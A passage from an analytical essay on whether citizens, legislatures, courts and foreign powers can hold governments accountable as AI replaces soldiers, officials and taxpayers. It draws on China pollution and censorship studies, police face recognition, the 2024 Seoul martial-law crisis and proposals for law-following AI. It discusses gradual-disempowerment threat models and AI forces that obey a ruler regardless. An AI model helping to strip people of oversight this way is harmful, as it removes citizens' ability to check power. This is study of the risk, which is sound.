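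Companies may be a more promising source of records than agencies. In November Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other Democrats asked 12 suppliers of the Department of Homeland Security, including Palantir, about their contracts and how they handle data. Ramirez wants to chair the subcommittee that oversees the department, and as chair she could follow up with subpoenas. Trump has told contractors to notify the White House of such requests, which may slow their answers.

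Congress also controls the budget, so it could refuse to fund a military AI project until the department fills the seven vacant posts and says who will monitor the system. GAO has already asked lawmakers to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

Compelling an official to testify is harder. If he defies a subpoena, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute him, and it answers to the president. The House can sue instead, but this can take years. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Democrats would need Republican votes to override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers, or to remove an impeached official, which takes two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate can reject Trump's nominees to the privacy board but cannot fill the seats itself. Congress also cannot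 reverse *Slaughter* with an ordinary law.

A majority also chooses what to investigate. Most of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson recorded in late November concerned Nvidia's chief executive and the export of chips to China, which were in the news. Secret uses of AI attract less attention, and a majority has less reason to look for them when its own party holds the White House. To avoid relying on the majority's choices, GAO could follow the example of Brazil's lottery and audit some government AI systems chosen at random each year. It could do this on its own initiative, without a new law, although the agencies might again refuse to answer.

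## Do the checks work in an authoritarian state, or in one that no longer depends on its people?

An experiment in China showed in 2020 that public complaints can restrain local officials even in a state without independent courts or free elections. The most likely reason is that the officials feared unrest. A government whose AI did the work of its soldiers, officials and taxpayers would have much less to fear from unrest. Its citizens might know exactly what it had done and still be unable to hold anyone accountable. No government is in that position today, so the evidence is indirect.

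### Complaints about pollution in China

China makes its largest industrial polluters measure their emissions automatically, and since 2013 local environmental bureaus have had to publish the readings as they come in. Regulators and the public can therefore see when a factory exceeds its limits, yet about a third of the factories exceeded theirs in 2019.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints would help by randomly dividing all 24,620 monitored firms into groups. From May to December 2020, volunteers recruited through three environmental organisations complained when firms in most of these groups broke a limit. For five-sevenths of the firms, they complained privately, by sending the local bureau a message or web form, calling its hotline, phoning the firm, or making both calls. For one-seventh, they posted the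 complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. They did not complain about the remaining firms.

| Complaint | Chance of a violation on a given day | Change in violations | Change in sulphur dioxide concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | | |
| Private | About 0.71% | −24% | Small and not statistically significant |
| Public | About 0.36% | −62% | −12% |

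The bureaus already had the pollution readings, so they learned from the complaints only that somebody was unhappy. When a complaint was public, everybody else could see this too. To test whether visibility mattered, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. The bureaus were about 40 per cent more likely to reply to those posts than to the others, and nearly 65 per cent more likely to document an inspection.

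Regulators might have neglected other factories to deal with these complaints. Buntaine and colleagues tested this by varying the share of firms open to complaints across cities. In cities where the share was higher, firms without complaints did not pollute noticeably more, and the air contained about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

Officials at two local bureaus said that local leaders wanted growth, so regulators were lenient with important factories, but that a protest about pollution could end a career. Threats by some volunteers to take the matter to a higher level of government made no measurable difference. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that fear of unrest mattered more than fear of supervision from above. The two fears are hard to separate, because a protest ends an official's career only if his superiors punish him for it.

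### Why rulers allow some complaints

The central government invited this kind of pressure. It set up a national complaints hotline in 2006 and later ordered local bureaus to open social media accounts. Rulers in Beijing have good reason to invite it, because a local official who protects a polluting factory gets the credit for growth while the resulting anger may turn against the whole regime. They learn from complaints where that anger is building. Obeying the limits was also fairly cheap, since most large polluters already owned the necessary equipment and switched it off at times to save energy.

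A central government might similarly welcome proof that a provincial governor had used her tax office against a rival's donors if it disliked her or feared a scandal, but it would not welcome proof that the president had ordered this. The experiment is good evidence that citizens can help an authoritarian government discipline its subordinates. It did not test whether citizens can discipline the government itself.

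Research on censorship in China shows roughly where the limits on online speech lay. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, aiming to capture them before censors removed them, and then repeatedly checked which had disappeared. Across 85 topics, scathing criticism of the government and its leaders was no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together, such as protests, and removed them whether they supported the government or attacked it.

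Other scholars disagree about the censors' aims. According to research cited in *Dilemma of Criticism*, the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues' data also predate Xi Jinping's rule. In 2013, China's highest court ruled that someone who posted a defamatory falsehood could go to prison if other users reposted it more than 500 times. People's freedom to criticise officials in 2011 is therefore weak evidence about what they can safely write today.

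Together, the two studies suggest that public complaints work only within narrow limits. Officials respond to a complaint because it might draw a crowd, but the censors' main task is to prevent crowds. The volunteers stayed within these limits by complaining about individual factories through approved channels, using data the government had published. Someone who posted evidence that the security services were using AI to track lawyers would probably be outside them.

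In 2011 censorship also took a lot of labour. People did most of it by hand, and a single website might employ up to 1,000 censors. AI that understands jokes and allusions could do this work with far fewer people. It could also separate useful complaints from dangerous ones more precisely, which would let a government learn from complaints while preventing protests.

### Face recognition and unrest

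Police AI may weaken the fear that made the complaints effective. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local government purchasing records. They found that when unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

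This alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because something else, such as a local boom, might lead to both. The researchers therefore used the weather to predict unrest, since it can affect whether people protest but has little direct connection with police contracts. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combinations of them, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

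Police bought AI where unrest was common, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. To test whether AI reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually encourages it. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police produced this reduction.

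Although the weather is close to random, the amount of AI that police forces bought is not, so forces that bought more may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The basic estimate is only weakly significant, though it becomes firmer when they control for population. News reports may also miss some protests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

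Another result concerns how many people a government needs. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Desk officers see the people they police on a screen, so they may be less likely to hesitate than patrol officers, who meet them in person.

Chinese police had been buying face recognition for years before the pollution experiment began, but public complaints still worked in 2020. The technology had not removed officials' fear of unrest by then. More capable systems might remove it, and local regulators would then have less reason to respond to complaints on Weibo.

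### When a government no longer needs its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people control institutions in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because institutions have always needed human labour and thought, and one that harmed too many people would eventually fail. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

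In their account, AI weakens both kinds. Governments adopt it because it is cheaper, more obedient and useful against foreign rivals, and each step may be reasonable. As they come to need people less, ignoring voters costs them less too. Nobody has to plan a coup for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues discuss three forms of dependence for states:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly willing to pay. Suppose citizens provide 90 per cent of its revenue and half of them stop paying. It loses 45 per cent of its income. If taxes on AI companies have reduced the citizens' share to 10 per cent, the same strike costs it only 5 per cent.
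- **Force.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government cannot do too much harm to the communities they come from. Automated forces would have no such ties.
- **Law.** Officials and judges decide how to apply rules to particular people, and often use that discretion to soften them. AI could take over much of this work and might make the law too complicated for people to follow without it.

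The best historical evidence for this forecast comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. But oil states have still needed people for security and administration, so they only show what happens when a state depends less on its people for revenue. Norway has also remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969. The forecast also assumes that AI will keep improving without interruption, a premise that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in several accounts of this kind. If progress stalled while machines still needed many human helpers, much of the old dependence would remain.

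If Kulveit and colleagues are right, better evidence would not be enough to restrain such a government, even if an observer filmed the abuse, an auditor verified the log and a newspaper published both. A court can punish a president only if somebody will arrest him, and an election can remove him only if his forces stop obeying him after he loses. If those forces are machines that obey him regardless, people may learn of the abuse but can no longer punish or remove him for it.

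### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea came close to testing how much human refusal matters on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night television address. Armed soldiers arrived at parliament by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*). Citizens, lawmakers and staff barricaded the entrances, and television showed the struggle live. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote down martial law unanimously, and Yoon gave way within six hours.

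Yoon's plan required the help of many people. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), the court that convicted him of leading an insurrection found that the plan involved blockading parliament, forming teams to arrest politicians, and occupying the election commission to remove its servers. The court also convicted his defence minister, the heads of the national and Seoul police, and parliament's own security chief, so several senior officials had cooperated.

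Forethought's policy post credits several commanders who refused orders. One officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, later told the Constitutional Court that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The barricades also held only because the soldiers did not open fire. If they had, the coup would have succeeded even with the country watching live.

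Refusal mattered again when the authorities came to arrest Yoon. In January 2025 he used his presidential guards to block the first attempt, but most of them did not resist the second. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and related offences in July 2026, while Yoon was still appealing against his life sentence for the insurrection (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). The courts could not have punished him if his guards had been machines that obeyed only him.

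Nobody can say how much the refusals contributed, because the crowd, the lawmakers' speed and poor planning also worked against Yoon. A ruler who needs soldiers can be stopped if enough of them refuse, but sometimes too few do. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders who obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

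### Acting before the dependence ends

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that governments still need their people, so voters, civil servants and soldiers could use that power now to insist on independent inspectors, copies of AI logs kept outside government, and limits on automated weapons. Norway is a somewhat encouraging example, since its democratic institutions were well established before the oil money arrived.

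For this to work, the inspectors would need their powers, staff and access before the government automated its police and army. After that, the government would have less reason to keep a promise to provide them. Citizens would also need to know how far automation had gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A similar measure for governments could estimate how many people's cooperation the state would need to carry out a mass arrest or close parliament.

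Such a number would matter because refusal becomes a much weaker check well before automation is complete. Suppose a ruler has 1,500 soldiers available to seal off a parliament.

| Soldiers needed alongside the machines | Refusals needed to stop him | Share of all soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 501 | 33% |
| 300 | 1,201 | 80% |
| 50 | 1,451 | 97% |

In the last case, the ruler still depends on human soldiers, but he can choose the 50 most loyal. An official could truthfully say that people remained in control of every operation.

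The weakest assumption is that people will see the danger while they can still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look pleasant, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Few voters would demand a return to slower human officials. Even if people secure institutions in time, those institutions would have to survive once a government could abolish them without risking a strike or a mutiny. Norway's example doesn't show whether they would, because Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army and ministries.

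### AI systems that obey the law

If machines replace the people who might refuse illegal orders, designers could build the machines to refuse them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law require AI agents to comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments. Unlike conscripts who obey out of fear, such agents would have no families to protect, and they might all refuse at the same time.

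The events in Seoul show how hard it would be for an AI system to judge whether an order is lawful. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, so Yoon's decree looked like a use of a real power. The Seoul court held that even such a declaration can be an insurrection if its purpose is to paralyse parliament. An AI system receiving orders that night would have had to judge Yoon's purpose within minutes. It would also have had little chance of knowing that he had not properly consulted his cabinet, which he later tried to cover up with a falsified proclamation.

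A narrow rule would be more reliable than a general instruction to obey the law. For instance, military systems could refuse ever to use force to stop lawmakers from meeting. The Seoul court read South Korean law as forbidding this even under martial law, so a system with such a rule would not have needed to decide whether the decree was valid. The rule might also block a justified use of force, such as keeping lawmakers out of a building that contained a bomb. But if it had an exception for emergencies, a ruler could invent an emergency. It would be safer to leave such cases to human officers whom parliament controls.

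Law-following AI would still require independent inspectors to test each system before the army deployed it and to prevent the army from retraining it later. Courts must also be able to correct the system's reading of the law.

The idea of law-following AI depends most on the law continuing to protect people. A ruler who controls the legislature can make peaceful protest a crime, and a law-following system would then help to arrest the protesters. Human officers might choose not to enforce such a law, as some have always done with laws they thought cruel. Perfect obedience to the law could therefore be worse for citizens of an authoritarian state than the uneven obedience of people. Exempting basic rights from changes in the law would help, but somebody would have to decide which rights to exempt and stop the ruler from changing the list.

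### Rival institutions with AI of their own

A legislature, a court or an opposition-run province with AI comparable to the government's could keep pace with it in searching records and preparing legal cases. It would need its own computers, budget and skilled staff before any crisis began, because a parliament that rented its AI from the interior ministry would lose access when it most needed it.

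An institution with comparable AI would still not have comparable force. A court might use its model to prove within minutes that an order to the army was illegal, but drones would keep following the order unless the court could also block their commands. One solution is to require two institutions to authorise any large domestic use of automated force. Giving each institution its own armed machines would be much more dangerous, because a constitutional dispute could then become a war.

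Kulveit and colleagues object that institutions can restrain one another without doing so on behalf of citizens, and that all of them have the same incentive to rely less on people. In 1215 England's barons forced King John to accept limits on his power in Magna Carta, but most of its protections did not extend to unfree peasants. A legislature and a presidency both funded by AI revenue could likewise divide power between themselves without protecting citizens.

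They also warn that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments, the state protects people from poverty but gains the power to stop paying them. The weakest assumption in this reply is therefore that rival institutions will keep needing the public. Elections help only while losing one has consequences, so citizens would need a role that the institutions could not agree to abolish, such as a right to sue before a jury that can suspend an AI system.

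### Pressure from suppliers and other countries

A government that does not need its own people may still need foreign trade, chips or software. Outsiders could then punish an abuse that citizens had exposed but could not stop. They would need evidence that can leave the country, an advance agreement on what would trigger a penalty, and control over something the government cannot soon replace. Without the agreement, each foreign government would have a reason to leave the burden of acting to others.

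Suppliers are the less dependable source of pressure. When Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense's terms, the department turned to Anthropic's competitors. In China, Beraja and colleagues counted 7,837 face-recognition firms, so police had many to choose from. Firms that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A company that refused such work would have given that advantage to a competitor.

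Foreign governments have more power over advanced chips, because only a few companies can make the best ones. The weakest assumption here is that they will use this power to protect another country's citizens. They may value that country's government as an ally or a customer, or want to sell it surveillance tools themselves. Even a determined embargo would work slowly. If chips last five years and a fifth need replacing each year, the government would still have about 80 per cent of its stock after the first year without imports. That might be enough time to build or smuggle replacements, while the remaining chips kept running the systems that protect its rulers.
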